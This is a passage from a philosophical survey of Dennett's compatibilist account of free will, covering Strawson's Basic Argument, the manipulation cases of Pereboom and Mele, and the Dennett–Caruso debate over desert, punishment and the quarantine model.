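Steward agrees with Dennett, against the incompatibilists, that the narrow method is useless for judging everyday claims about what people could have done, but she thinks the broad method misdescribes these claims as well. Suppose I regret turning right at a junction and say that I could have turned left. I recall that no barrier stood in the way, no sign forbade the turn, and nobody was holding a gun to my head, which are all facts about the actual world.

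Suppose that Austin missed his putt because a duck quacked. Dennett would have us consider similar situations without the quack. If Austin holes the putt in all of them, he *would* have holed it. If he holes it in most, he very probably would have. If he holes it in some, he *might* have, but so might a lucky beginner. None of these results means that he *could* have holed it, in the sense that credits him with a skill. Steward concludes that "could" ascribes an ability that the golfer really had, one that made success likely when he tried.

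Dennett might reply that looking at similar cases is how we find out whether someone has an ability, whatever the sentence means. That reply seems enough to defend his use of the method in practice, but it doesn't answer Steward's claim about meaning. From that claim, she concludes that in a world with only one physically possible future, no avoided fate could have come about. We may still call what eaters do "avoidance", but what they avoid was never possible. Since everyday life is full of true claims about what could have happened, she thinks we would need a very good reason to believe in determinism at all.

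This goes further than her account of ability allows. A golfer whose actions are determined can still be skilled, and his skill can make success likely, so determinism does not conflict with "Austin could have holed it" as she explains it. The conflict has to come from claims about opportunities, such as turning left at the junction, and she acknowledges that she says little about those in her paper.

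### Effort and foresight

Even the modest result that avoiders in a deterministic world avoid harms is useful, because many people fear that determinism would make their efforts pointless. If it is already settled that a patient will recover, that may be because she is going to see a doctor, so she still has reason to go. In the same way, the starting grid settles that the glider will not reach whatever lies behind the eater, but without the eater the glider would have carried on. Dennett told Reason that fatalism is "determinism with you left out". He added that nothing guaranteed Kennedy's assassination whatever people did, since it would not have happened as it did if Kennedy had overslept.

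The patient could reply that whether she sees the doctor is settled too. That may be true, but it gives her no reason to stay at home. If she stays at home because of this argument, the argument is one of the causes of her remaining ill.

Dennett also claimed that we have *more* freedom if determinism is true. If you have to cross a field in a thunderstorm, he said, you are better off if lightning follows patterns, because you may be able to time your run. If our genes affected our health at random, we could only wait, as in Russian roulette, whereas reliable effects let us take precautions. He told the sociologist Laurie Taylor (2003), in *An outrageous optimist finds freedom in the cells*, that the predictability science discovers makes more things avoidable.

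Foresight needs regularity, which is different from determinism. Dennett himself mentions chaos alongside randomness as something that would leave us helpless, and chaos can occur in a deterministic world. Conversely, a genetic test that reveals only a 60 per cent risk of a disease can be very useful, even if the outcome also depends on chance. An agent trying to avoid something benefits from a world that is predictable enough on the scale at which it has to act, and an indeterministic world can be like that too.

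### A fixed block of time

Some of Dennett's earlier remarks seem to contradict the avoiders argument. In *Elbow Room*, he asked readers to imagine all of space and time laid out at once, and observed that this picture has no branches, because only one history actually happens. "If the past is unchangeable, the future is unavoidable," he wrote, and he meant this to be true even if determinism is false. Nineteen years later, he argued that a great deal is avoidable.

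The two positions are consistent. Nobody can avoid the events that will happen, but people constantly avoid harms that therefore never happen. However, reconciling the positions this way supports Steward's first reading, on which people avoid only things that do not happen.

Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, argues that the block picture fits badly with the rest of Dennett's philosophy. In his account of agency, selves emerge gradually, boundaries shift, and free will is "smeared out over time, not measured at instants". Yet he defines determinism by what is possible at an instant, and his model world has exact states, cells that flip with no intermediate state, and a rule that has no history. She adds that gliders and eaters are patterns only for people watching the screen. The rule operates on cells, so recognising a pattern makes no difference inside that world, whereas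 living things in ours act on the patterns they recognise. She thinks Dennett's story of evolving freedom would fit better with a universe that has no bottom level and whose laws may themselves evolve, though she offers this as a possibility he overlooked and not as a theory of free will.

Her charge of a bad fit is only partly fair. A timeless record can describe a process that takes time. The five stages of the eater's meal are printed together, and they still show the eater losing a cell and recovering. Dennett can also say that a decision stretches over many instants, each with an exact state, just as it takes several frames to show that a glider moves. And a computer in the Life world could respond to patterns among its inputs, so recognition could happen inside that world and not only in someone watching the screen.

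Brincker's objection to picturing history as a block is harder to answer. If we imagine the whole of history laid out, we see a single line without branches. But someone who believes the future is open will say there is not yet a whole history to imagine, so Dennett's picture assumes what he uses it to prove. Dennett doesn't need the picture, since a person who ducks avoids the ball whether or not later moments already exist.

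## Whether anyone can be responsible for a self they did not start

Jane can find fault with her habits and change them, as Dennett's account of free will requires. But she judges her habits by standards she already has. If she revises those standards too, she relies on others to do it, and her first standards came from her genes and upbringing. The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks this shows that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything.

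### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets out what he calls the Basic Argument. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. When you act for a reason, what you do depends on how you are mentally, which includes your preferences, values and ideals.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are mentally, at least in some crucial respects.
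3. To be truly responsible for that, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. You could make such a choice only if you already had some principles of choice, P1.
5. So you must be truly responsible for having P1, which means that you must have chosen P1.
6. You could choose P1 only if you already had earlier principles, P2, and the same goes for them.
7. True responsibility would therefore take an infinite series of choices, which nobody can complete.

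The argument does not depend on determinism. Chance events may change how someone is, but she isn't responsible for those either.

Suppose that Jane, at 35, adopts her rule of waiting a day before she keeps something embarrassing to herself, because she wants her friends to be able to trust her. She began to care about that at 20, after a lie of hers hurt a friend. Hurting her friend affected her so strongly because she had learned as a small child to mind other people's pain, which she learned easily because she was born with a gentle temperament. Each change relied on the standards left by the previous one, and nobody chose the first standards.

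Let S₀ be Jane's first standards, E₀ her early experience, and R the way her mind revises her standards in response to new experience. Then S₁ = R(S₀, E₀), S₂ = R(S₁, E₁), and so on. Jane didn't choose S₀, E₀ or R, so on Strawson's view she isn't truly responsible for S₁. If she later improves R, she does so using the R she already had.

In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson accepts that people can try to change themselves and succeed, but he argues that which changes they aim at, what steps they take and how far they get all depend on how they already were. He concludes that how we are is, in the end, a matter of good or bad luck.

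He means a responsibility so extreme that, if we had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that God could justly punish some of us with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. A person can believe in this kind of responsibility without believing in heaven and hell, and he thinks many atheists believe in it.

### Whether ultimate responsibility is worth wanting

Dennett agrees that this kind of ultimate responsibility is impossible. He says it would require us to be the original cause of ourselves, "like God!", and calls this "nonsense". But he adds that lacking such responsibility is no moral blemish, so the two philosophers disagree about whether its absence matters.

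People may have had the idea of self-creation in mind even if it is incoherent. Strawson compares it to a round square, which we can see is impossible because we understand the description. He also quotes people who believed in self-creation. Kant wrote that man must have made himself good or evil by his own free choice. The historian E. H. Carr thought that normal adults are responsible for their own personality, and John Patten, a British education minister, thought it self-evident that "each individual chooses whether to be good or bad".

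Strawson traces the belief to ordinary choices. You arrive at a shop as it is closing, meaning to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake, and someone on the steps is collecting for Oxfam. What you do next seems completely up to you. Strawson thinks even someone who accepts the Basic Argument will feel this as she stands there.

However, the story is awkward for step 2. You feel responsible on the steps of the shop without considering whether you created your own character. Strawson acknowledges that ordinary thought includes both the view that full awareness of the choice is enough for responsibility and the view that we must also be responsible for how we are. He rejects the first view because it conflicts with the Basic Argument. But step 2 gets much of its support from ordinary thought, so he needs some further reason to trust the second view over the first.

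In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman uses the debate about moral luck to make a similar objection. By Thomas Nagel's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, moral luck occurs when we judge someone for what he does even though a significant part of it depends on factors beyond his control. Suppose two drivers speed home, and one hits a bump and kills a pedestrian. Most people blame that driver more, though neither had control over the bump. Hartman argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand for self-creation, and that this undermines Strawson's argument.

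Dennett's own objection to step 2 is that we never apply it to anything else. Harris is the author of his book, although other people taught him to read, write and argue. If he isn't really its author, Dennett says, he should take his name off the cover. Strawson can accept the comparison, because he grants that normal adults are fully responsible for what they do in the compatibilist sense, which he considers important. He objects only when compatibilists treat that sense as more than it is. Dennett and Strawson still disagree about whether blame and praise need the stronger sense, which is a question about desert.

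John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, shares Dennett's view that responsibility is compatible with determinism. But Fischer (2003), reviewing *Freedom Evolves*, complains that Dennett dismisses a freedom that people have cared about for thousands of years, the freedom to take any of several paths that branch off from the actual past. When we deliberate, he says, a benefit gives us a reason only if it lies on a path we can reach from here. Fischer returned to the dispute in 2005, when the journal *Metaphilosophy* published a discussion of the book. He also uses the term "Basic Argument", but as *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument* (2017) makes clear, he means the consequence argument, not Strawson's.

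Dennett conceded in his reply, *Natural Freedom*, that some definable varieties of free will are incompatible with determinism, but asked whether they matter and who has the burden of proof. Fischer's position seems stronger here, since one can coherently wish for several open paths, and the wish isn't foolish just because we manage without them. The wish to have created oneself from nothing is different, because nobody can describe what it would be like for it to come true. Dennett's reply that such freedom is "not worth wanting" therefore works much better against Strawson than against Fischer.

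### Mammals without a first mammal

Even if ultimate responsibility is out of reach, Dennett has to explain how a creature that begins with no responsibility can come to have some. To do this, he uses a false proof that there are no mammals, adapted from the philosopher David Sanford. Its premises are that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that there have been only finitely many mammals. A single mammal would then need an endless line of mammal mothers, so there can't have been any mammals.

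The premise that every mammal has a mammal for a mother must be false, though nobody can point to the mother and child for whom it fails. Over a very long time, animals that were clearly not mammals had descendants that clearly were. In the same way, Dennett thinks, Jane's choice today is up to her because it comes from recent choices that were up to her, and those came from earlier ones. The chain goes back to a time when there was too little of Jane for anything to be up to her, and it need not include a first choice that made her responsible.

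In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett aimed the mammal proof at the consequence argument, which it does not fit. Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, suggests that Dennett may have confused that argument with Strawson's Basic Argument. The Basic Argument is a more suitable target because it goes back one step at a time, as the mammal proof does. Dennett had used the same comparison in 1984 against an earlier version of the Basic Argument by Paul Edwards, and he used it against Strawson himself in 2013.

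The comparison with mammals shows that one common way of putting the regress is faulty, because the lack of a first responsible choice does not imply that there are no responsible choices. We can describe the traits that accumulated on the way to mammals, such as fur, milk and a new kind of jaw, and an animal with all of these is a mammal whatever its ancestors were. Dennett can likewise list the abilities a child accumulates, such as remembering her mistakes and responding to reasons. If responsibility consists in having enough of these abilities, a child can gradually become responsible, just as mammals gradually evolved from animals that were not mammals.

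Strawson thinks responsibility depends on where a person's abilities came from, rather than on the abilities themselves. At every stage they came from an earlier state of the person and from her surroundings, so on his view responsibility never builds up along the way. The mammal comparison therefore makes Dennett's view easier to understand and shows that it is consistent, but it gives someone who accepts step 2 no reason to reject that step.

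It may seem that Dennett could say more, because a starting point can fade. Suppose that we could measure how much people value honesty, and that each revision moved a person halfway from her old value to the value that her latest experience suggests:

Sₙ₊₁ = (Sₙ + Eₙ) / 2

If two people begin 100 points apart and then have the same experiences, the gap between them halves with each revision. After ten revisions it is 100/1024, or less than a tenth of a point, so their first standards have almost no influence on how honest they are now. This does not defeat Strawson's argument, because experience replaced those standards, and they did not choose their experiences either. Even if Jane chose some of hers, for example by choosing her friends, she did so by the standards she had at the time. The fading of our first standards therefore frees us from our childhood without making us the source of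 ourselves.

### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane agrees with Strawson that to be responsible for what we do, we must be partly responsible for how we are. He thinks we can be, because some of our choices, like that of the businesswoman who witnesses an assault, are undetermined, and we help to make ourselves by making them. On his view, the regress stops at these self-forming actions.

Kane thinks responsibility must enter a life at some special event, a self-forming action, because otherwise there would be no responsibility in it. In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett compares a self-forming action to a first mammal. He gives several reasons against relying on such events.

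One of Dennett's objections to Kane is that the undetermined choices his view requires would be undetectable. Suppose two women deliberate equally well and have led similar lives. In one, quantum events settled certain hard choices. In the other, an ordinary deterministic process in the brain settled them, in a way nobody could predict. On Kane's view only the first could be responsible for anything, but no friend, judge or psychologist could tell which woman she was, and neither could the women themselves. Lemos grants Dennett that on this view we can never know who is responsible.

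Dennett also objects to Kane's account of how the undetermined event belongs to the agent. Kane says the event must be "responsive to the dynamics within the agent's own will". Dennett answers that if it responds to what is going on in the businesswoman, then that at least partly settles it, and to that extent it isn't a coin flip. If it doesn't respond, it makes no difference that it happened inside her. This argument is too quick, since an event can respond to something without being settled by it, as when her strong sympathy raises the chance of her stopping to 80 per cent. But she still doesn't control what remains undetermined.

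Third, he argues that a fair lottery is no less fair if the organisers draw the winning number before they sell the tickets. Similarly, all the "lottery tickets" of your life could be in your brain at birth. As long as nobody could find out what they were, you would be as safe from exploitation as if chance events occurred each time you made a choice.

The lottery example establishes Dennett's point about exploitation, but Kane cares about whether a choice begins with the person who makes it. If the businesswoman's tickets were there at birth, events before she existed had already settled that she would stop to help, so her choice did not begin with her. A late draw would prevent that, but only by replacing the earlier causes with a chance event. She is no more the author of that event than of her genes, so she still would not have started herself. Strawson sides with Dennett on this point,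 since random factors she isn't responsible for can't make her responsible for how she is.

### Partial credit

Harris writes that he cannot take credit for not having the soul of a psychopath. Dennett agrees that Harris cannot take credit for the luck of his birth and his normal moral education. But he argues that people with this luck learn that they have a duty to maintain and improve their competence, and that some work much harder at this than others, so Harris can take partial credit for having looked after what he was given.

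Strawson could reply that looking after it was also a result of how Harris already was. If credit for something requires credit for all of its causes, even partial credit is impossible, so calling the credit partial does not answer the regress by itself. Dennett must also claim that credit can begin at some point along a chain of causes, as he thinks mammals did along a line of descent.

In daily life, we give people credit for their work even when others helped make them able to do it. A teacher who praises a pupil for a good essay does not withdraw the praise on learning that the pupil's parents read to her every night, though the teacher may think the parents deserve some credit too. She would withdraw it if she learned that the parents had written the essay. Their reading helps explain why the pupil could write a good essay, but her own work was still one of the causes.

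### Whether luck evens out

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett imagined a race in which runners get head starts of different lengths depending on their birthdays. This would be grossly unfair in a sprint but would hardly matter in a marathon, where other good and bad luck would have larger effects. He held that luck in life similarly tends to average out.

Bruce Waller, an American philosopher, called this absurd in *Against Moral Responsibility* (2011). Unusually, he thinks that free will is compatible with determinism but moral responsibility is not. He objects to moral responsibility mainly because he thinks it is unfair. According to *Singling Out the Agent*, a review of his book, Waller holds that forces beyond their control shaped the people we want to blame, so we would be punishing them for bad luck.

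Luck can average out over time even as the gaps it creates between people widen. Suppose you repeatedly toss a coin and move one step up or down depending on the result. After 100 tosses, your average luck per toss will typically be about a tenth of a step, and you will be about ten steps from where you began. After 10,000 tosses, the average will typically be down to about a hundredth of a step, but the distance will be up to about a hundred steps.

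Early advantages can also compound. If one child's knowledge grows by 5 per cent a year and another's by 4, then after forty years the first will know nearly half as much again, even if they started with the same amount. Dennett seems to concede part of this in his review of *Against Moral Responsibility*. He insists that it isn't absurd to think luck averages out, but he also says that the reason for having institutions such as law is that without them advantage and disadvantage would probably grow. If so, a society has to make luck average out, and many do it badly. Waller has the stronger argument on this point.

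Dennett has a stronger reply, which requires only that most people have enough luck to become competent, not that everyone has equal luck. On his account, responsibility is like finishing a race rather than winning it, and a runner who starts well behind can still finish.

Waller tests Dennett's view with two women, Ann and Barbara, who both meet Dennett's requirements for responsibility. Facing the same choice, Barbara chooses well and Ann chooses badly, because of causes beyond Ann's control. Lemos thinks the example shows a flaw in Dennett's view. Dennett answers that no controller can control everything, including all of its own controls, so if control required this, nothing would ever control anything. He then asks what we would find if we could look closely enough at Ann's brain.

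Ann and Barbara might have been running the same "program", with a random digit coming up 0 in one and 1 in the other. Then there is nothing in Ann to repair, and Dennett sees no reason to call her incompetent. But this hardly supports blaming her more than Barbara, since he says she has nothing to regret except that an uninformed choice turned out badly. Alternatively, Ann might reason less well than Barbara. Dennett would then say that she reasons well enough, as a nervous driver may still deserve a licence. That answer is reasonable for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't address Waller's complaint that Ann had a harder task than Barbara for reasons that had nothing to do with her.

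Dennett and Caruso (2021) continue the dispute in *Just Deserts*. Dennett says that we know about luck and can allow for it, for example by staying off the roads when there is black ice, asking for advice and avoiding temptation. Caruso replies that who is able to do these things is itself a matter of luck, and cites the philosopher Neil Levy's view that we cannot undo luck with more luck. Caruso thinks he could have become a killer if he had grown up in a war and had to choose, at thirteen, whether to join one armed group, join its enemy or see his family massacred.

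Dennett agrees that luck cannot undo luck but says that work and skill can. He quotes the gambler Alex Bird: "The harder I work, the luckier I get." Someone without the character for hard work may still have a devoted coach, or a brush with death that changes her. Caruso would point out that these are also luck. Still, something can come from luck without being luck. If a village draws lots for violin lessons, the girl who wins is lucky to have learned, but when she plays in tune tonight, that isn't luck. Caruso's argument shows that skilled people should be modest and that unskilled people have often had a bad deal, but not that skill and luck are the same.

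### Pereboom's four cases

In all these examples the luck is nobody's doing. Other arguments start from people whom someone else has deliberately made the way they are. In the best known, which Derk Pereboom published in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. There are four versions:

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists steer his brain by something like radio, pressing buttons just before he begins to reason |
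| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to give selfish reasons great weight, and never interfere again |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously in selfish thinking when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | He grew up in the ordinary way, in a deterministic world |

In all four cases, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He isn't acting on an irresistible desire, he approves of the desires he acts on, and he would have acted differently if his reasons had been different enough. Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in every case.

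Dennett refuses to look for a sharp line between neighbouring cases, for the same reason that he won't look for the first mammal. But he does say that control by others matters, because a responsible agent "is not being controlled by another agent". Other people control Plum completely in Case 1, less as the series goes on, and not at all in Case 4. Dennett can therefore say that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and is responsible in Case 4, with unclear cases between. He adds that hardships in a person's background, such as poverty and abuse, should affect our decisions about blame.

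Pereboom replies that Plum seems no more responsible if we replace the neuroscientists in Case 1 with a machine that came together by accident and happens to send the same signals. If so, Dennett is wrong that the presence of another agent is what excused Plum.

A defender of Dennett can accept this and ask how the signals affect Plum's reasoning. If they would cancel any change of mind, Plum cannot respond to reasons, and he fails Dennett's test whoever or whatever sends them. If they only push him towards selfishness and leave him able to reason against it, he is more like someone in a foul temper, and it is no longer obvious that he bears no responsibility. Case 2 is harder, because nobody interferes with Plum's reasoning once it is running. The defender has to say that if Plum can notice his selfishness, criticise it and change, he is responsible, even though scientists gave it to him.

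### Mele's philosophers and a goddess

Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, thinks a person's history matters as well as her present abilities. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes a hard-working philosopher and her colleague Beth, who is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with copies of her colleague's. The two women now have the same values and reason equally well, but Beth's devotion to philosophy does not seem to be her own.

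Dennett discussed Mele's example in *Freedom Evolves*, and Mele defended it in the 2005 *Metaphilosophy* discussion. In *Natural Freedom*, Dennett objects that Mele's thought experiments rely on what is merely logically possible. Nobody knows how to replace a person's values and leave the rest of her mind in order. Fischer had already pointed out that Dennett uses many simplified stories himself, and asked why Dennett's should count for more.

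Dennett's own account can explain what went wrong in this example, so he does not have to dismiss it. Beth could revise her values for reasons, and the brainwashers bypassed that ability. She is also wrong about how she came to love philosophy, which makes it hard for her to reconsider that love. If she learned the truth, thought it over for some years and kept her new values, they would gradually become hers.

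In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele describes a case in which the manipulator has no earlier self to bypass. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the complete state of the world and all its laws, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie has excellent self-control. Without any further intervention from Diana, he deliberates rationally, judges that the action that will bring about the event is best, and does it.

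Mele sets out an argument from this case, although he does not commit himself to its conclusion:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and an ordinary one in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

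Suppose a second man is exactly like Ernie, atom for atom, and has the same life, but his parents conceived him in the usual way. Ernie's dispositions come from a design, while the other man inherited his. Dennett has to explain what could make one of them responsible and not the other.

Dennett's requirement that no other agent control us suggests that Diana makes Ernie unfree, even if determinism alone would not. She has information about Ernie and goals for him, which the past and the laws of nature lack. Her foresight is perfect, so she doesn't need feedback to control him. But then Ernie loses his freedom because of an intention that Diana had before he existed and that never affected how he thinks. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's insistence that responsibility depends on what a person is able to do.

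The other answer is to reject line 1 and say that Ernie is as responsible as his double. Dennett's account supports this better. Ernie can take advice, notice his mistakes and change his habits, even though Diana knows how he will use these abilities. She is responsible too, just as someone who talks a friend into a crime shares the blame. We may feel that Ernie is a puppet because real-life manipulators watch their victims, exploit their weaknesses and act again when they resist. Diana does none of this, so the feeling may mislead us about her case.

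Many people will still find it hard to blame Ernie once they know about Diana. An incompatibilist will say they have finally noticed something that was also true of the other man, who had no more say than Ernie in how he began. Dennett can reply that they are looking at how Ernie began and no longer at what he can do. Neither man started himself, and the zygote case gives no new reason, beyond those Strawson had already given, for thinking that responsibility requires starting oneself.

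## What responsibility and desert this freedom supports

On Dennett's account, Ernie and his double are both responsible for what they do, though neither created himself. Being responsible might mean only that other people may fairly ask them to explain themselves and to change, or it might also mean that they deserve to suffer when they do wrong. In Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), an interview with Dennett and Gregg Caruso, Dennett says that free will would be uninteresting if it had nothing to do with moral responsibility. He thinks competent adults can deserve punishment, but he rejects the usual theory of why they deserve it.

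### The moral agents club

In the interview with Cashin-Garbutt, Dennett compares having free will to "being a member of the moral agents club". People qualify if they can act on reasons that others give them. Members can make promises, sign contracts and run their own lives, and the other members hold them responsible for how they do it.

Jane's membership depends both on whether she can follow an argument and change her mind and on her society counting that ability as grounds for membership. In his review of Waller's book, Dennett uses baseball to show how these fit together. A ball hit 350 feet may be a home run, while one hit 348 feet is only a fly ball. No law of physics makes those two feet important, but the home run is real and can win the game. In the same way, it can be a fact that Jan is morally responsible and Fran is not, even though people drew the line between them. In his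 abstract for CMU Humanists, he extends his comparison of free will with money to moral responsibility, which he calls a status that cultures have developed and maintained.

A society cannot give someone the status of a responsible agent by decree. A law that held two-year-olds to their promises would fail, just as coins made of ice would fail as money. But the comparison with money also implies that a society could set the threshold for that status elsewhere, or do without the status altogether, as Caruso recommends.

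Responsibility depends on a person's competence at the time she acts. In *Dennett on Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, McElvery reports a lecture in which Dennett said that people who lose their competence through no fault of their own are no longer responsible. So Jane has an excuse if a stranger drugged her drink, but not if she drank too much, because Dennett thinks members have a duty to look after their own competence.

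### Penalties as the price of living together

Dennett's case for punishment starts from promises. Suppose you promise me something, I arrange my week around it, and you break your word without an excuse. Dennett thinks I am right to blame you, because everyone needs to be able to count on competent people.

Contracts are detailed promises, and many include a penalty for failing to deliver. If you fail and refuse to pay the penalty, I can sue you. If you also defy the court, the state may eventually use force. In the review, Dennett says that by signing you tacitly agreed to all of these steps. He does not think anyone coerced you, because he considers a world with contracts a wonderful bargain compared with one without them.

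Dennett makes the same point with football. A player who commits a serious foul gets a red card, and he cannot avoid it by describing his childhood. The referee considers only what the player did. The people who write the rules consider what makes a good game, and they keep red cards because football would not work without them. In his foreword to Dennett and Caruso's book, Pereboom describes a legal system with the same two levels. Its judges look back at the offence, while good effects such as public safety justify the practice of punishment.

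Critics have long objected that theories justifying punishment by its effects would let a state punish an innocent person whenever this was useful. The two levels help Dennett answer this objection. A referee who sent off an innocent player to calm the crowd would be breaking the rules, even if it worked. Competent people would also be unlikely to accept rules that let them be treated this way.

Waller replies that agreeing to a game does not make it fair, since you could agree to play tennis in boots that weigh ten pounds each against an opponent in proper shoes. Dennett answers that almost everybody agrees to play the responsibility game, and that people keep revising its rules, so it is probably about as fair as anyone could make it. In Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"*, Waller objects that someone who dislikes football can take up backgammon,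 but the only way to leave society is to become a hermit. This is a good objection, because if people have no real alternative, their continuing to play is weak evidence that the rules are fair. Dennett would do better to ask which rules competent people would accept if they could choose.

Waller also fears the effect on those who do well. They are uncomfortable benefiting from a system that is only "fair enough", so they persuade themselves that it is completely fair and stop asking why others do badly.

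Air traffic controllers report their mistakes more honestly when nobody blames them, and Waller would like to extend this approach. Dennett's strongest point against him is that the approach works because a controller who abused it could still lose his job or his freedom. Waller admitted that he had no complete alternative to blame, but he thought it worth trying to develop one.

### Basic desert

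Someone deserves punishment in the *basic* sense if she deserves it just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not punishing her would do any good. *Retributivism* is the view that desert in this sense justifies punishment.

Pereboom's foreword includes a test case that goes back to Kant. A man murders everyone else on a remote island. He cannot reform or escape, and nobody will ever visit. Punishing him would protect no one and teach no one anything, so anyone who still thinks he ought to suffer believes in basic desert. In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso imagines an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after death, when doing so can no longer influence anyone.

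Dennett calls retributivism "a hopeless muddle". He admits that we feel the retributive urge, for example when a film villain sails off to his private island and a shark eats him, but he thinks our institutions have tamed this urge and put it to use. Kant held that a society should execute its condemned murderers even if it was about to come to an end, and Dennett suspects that almost nobody today would agree. Caruso, however, thinks belief in basic desert is widespread and dominates the legal system.

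Both men therefore deny that anyone has basic desert. Boudry, reviewing their book, observes that Dennett shares all of Caruso's doubts but thinks the sceptic is denying something that could not exist anyway.

### Caruso's arguments

Caruso has two main arguments that we lack the free will that basic desert requires. In one, *hard incompatibilism*, he rules out the rival views. He uses manipulation cases like Pereboom's Professor Plum against compatibilists, and raises the problem of luck in undetermined decisions against libertarians such as Kane. Some libertarians say that the agent herself causes the decision, rather than any event in her. Caruso thinks this would give her enough control but conflicts with our best physics. He concludes that only scepticism is left.

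His other argument, *hard luck*, is that luck in our characters and circumstances rules out free will whether or not determinism is true.

If these arguments succeed, they refute a kind of desert that Dennett has already given up. Dennett also rejects the comparison with Plum because, he argues, our past does not control us. Caruso accepts that a reasonable adult has a kind of control that someone with severe mental illness lacks, but he denies that this control is enough for basic desert.

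In *Rejecting Retributivism* (2023), a summary of his 2021 book, Caruso adds an argument for people who are undecided about basic desert. Punishment does serious harm, he argues, so whoever inflicts it needs a very strong justification. The case for basic desert faces serious objections that nobody has answered. Retributive punishment is therefore wrong even if we are not sure that basic desert is an illusion. Elsewhere he compares the standard he wants to proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials. In *Embracing Retributivism*, published in The Philosopher, a critic complains that Caruso calls himself a sceptic but flatly denies moral responsibility. That may be a fair description of his own view, but this argument requires only doubt about basic desert.

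The same argument counts somewhat against Dennett. He does not rely on basic desert, but he too wants the state to harm people, because he thinks civilisation cannot do without it. He cites experiments, beginning with one by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, in which people behaved worse after reading that free will is an illusion. Later attempts to repeat that result have mostly failed. His claim that rules need some kind of enforcement is better supported, but Caruso agrees with it.

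### The quarantine model

Caruso's alternative to punishment develops an analogy of Pereboom's:

1. Criminals are not responsible for their crimes in the basic-desert sense.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible, in any sense, for having caught them.
3. The state may still quarantine carriers sometimes, because people have a right to protect themselves and others from harm.
4. For similar reasons, the state may detain a dangerous criminal who does not deserve it.

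Since the justification is self-defence, the state may do no more than safety requires. Just as a cold doesn't justify quarantine, some minor crimes might justify only monitoring the offender. The state should try to rehabilitate the people it detains, as doctors try to cure those in quarantine. If it fails, it still may not make their lives more miserable than necessary.

Quarantine is also a sign that public health measures have failed, so Caruso puts prevention first. He wants the justice system to tackle the causes of crime, which he says include poverty, homelessness, mental illness and exposure to violence.

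Dennett objects that a quarantine can last indefinitely. He says few people would gladly give up their moral responsibility if it meant being detained until the authorities thought them safe, instead of serving a fixed punishment and then being released. He credits the philosopher Stephen White with the related point that a detainee who wants to go home has to show that he can do otherwise in future, which is just as hard to judge as a defendant's claim that he could not have done otherwise and so should not be blamed.

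The legal philosopher Michael Corrado, also a free-will sceptic, has raised a similar objection. Caruso replies in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model* by recommending a maximum sentence of about twenty years, with extensions only if the state can show that the prisoner is still dangerous. Norway has a system of this kind. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people there in 2011, received 21 years, which the state can extend by five years at a time. In the United States, one prisoner in seven is serving a life sentence or a term longer than he can expect to live. Caruso also cites a 2016 study by the Brennan Center for Justice, which found little public-safety reason for holding 39 per cent of American prisoners, about 576,000 people. These figures count heavily against American practice but not against Dennett, who also wants much shorter sentences.

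### Offenders as patients

Suppose the state locks up a mugger, enrols him in a treatment programme and warns his neighbours about him, but never blames him. Dennett thinks this would be a poor way to treat a competent adult, because it would make him a kind of patient, like a madman confined for public safety. Normal adults, Dennett says, even unlucky ones, do not want to be excused and left out of the moral realm.

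*Retributivism and the objective attitude* (Jeppsson 2024) discusses a version of this argument that draws on P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father. P. F. Strawson distinguished the participant attitude, in which we argue with people, thank them and resent what they do, from the objective attitude, in which we try to manage or treat them. If blame belongs to the participant attitude, blaming an offender may be a way of respecting him.

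In *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, Caruso (2023) replies that whether an offender responds to reasons still matters on his model. If he does, the state should treat him in ways that appeal to his reason. Others can protest at what he did, ask him to explain it, and try to show him why he should change. Nobody does this to a patient with measles, so the charge is partly unfair. Dennett can still ask what happens if the offender refuses to cooperate. The state would go on holding him, and he might see little difference between that and punishment. Caruso thinks the two differ because a state that punishes someone intends to harm him, while one that quarantines him must minimize the harm.

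In the same paper, Caruso answers Kelly McCormick, who raises a different problem. If nobody deserves blame, in one sense everyone is innocent, so it is unclear why the state should not detain people who seem likely to commit crimes but have not yet committed any. Caruso answers that predictions of violence are unreliable and that states would probably misuse such a power. He also thinks competent people who respond to reasons are entitled to a presumption of harmlessness. He would make an exception for a man who has been drugged and is virtually certain to kill within the week, because the drug has destroyed his ability to respond to reasons.

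Caruso here gives people a protected status because they can respond to reasons, much like membership in Dennett's club. People with Caruso's status have the same protection from interference as Dennett's members, but nobody may punish them for breaking the rules.

### Whether this is real desert

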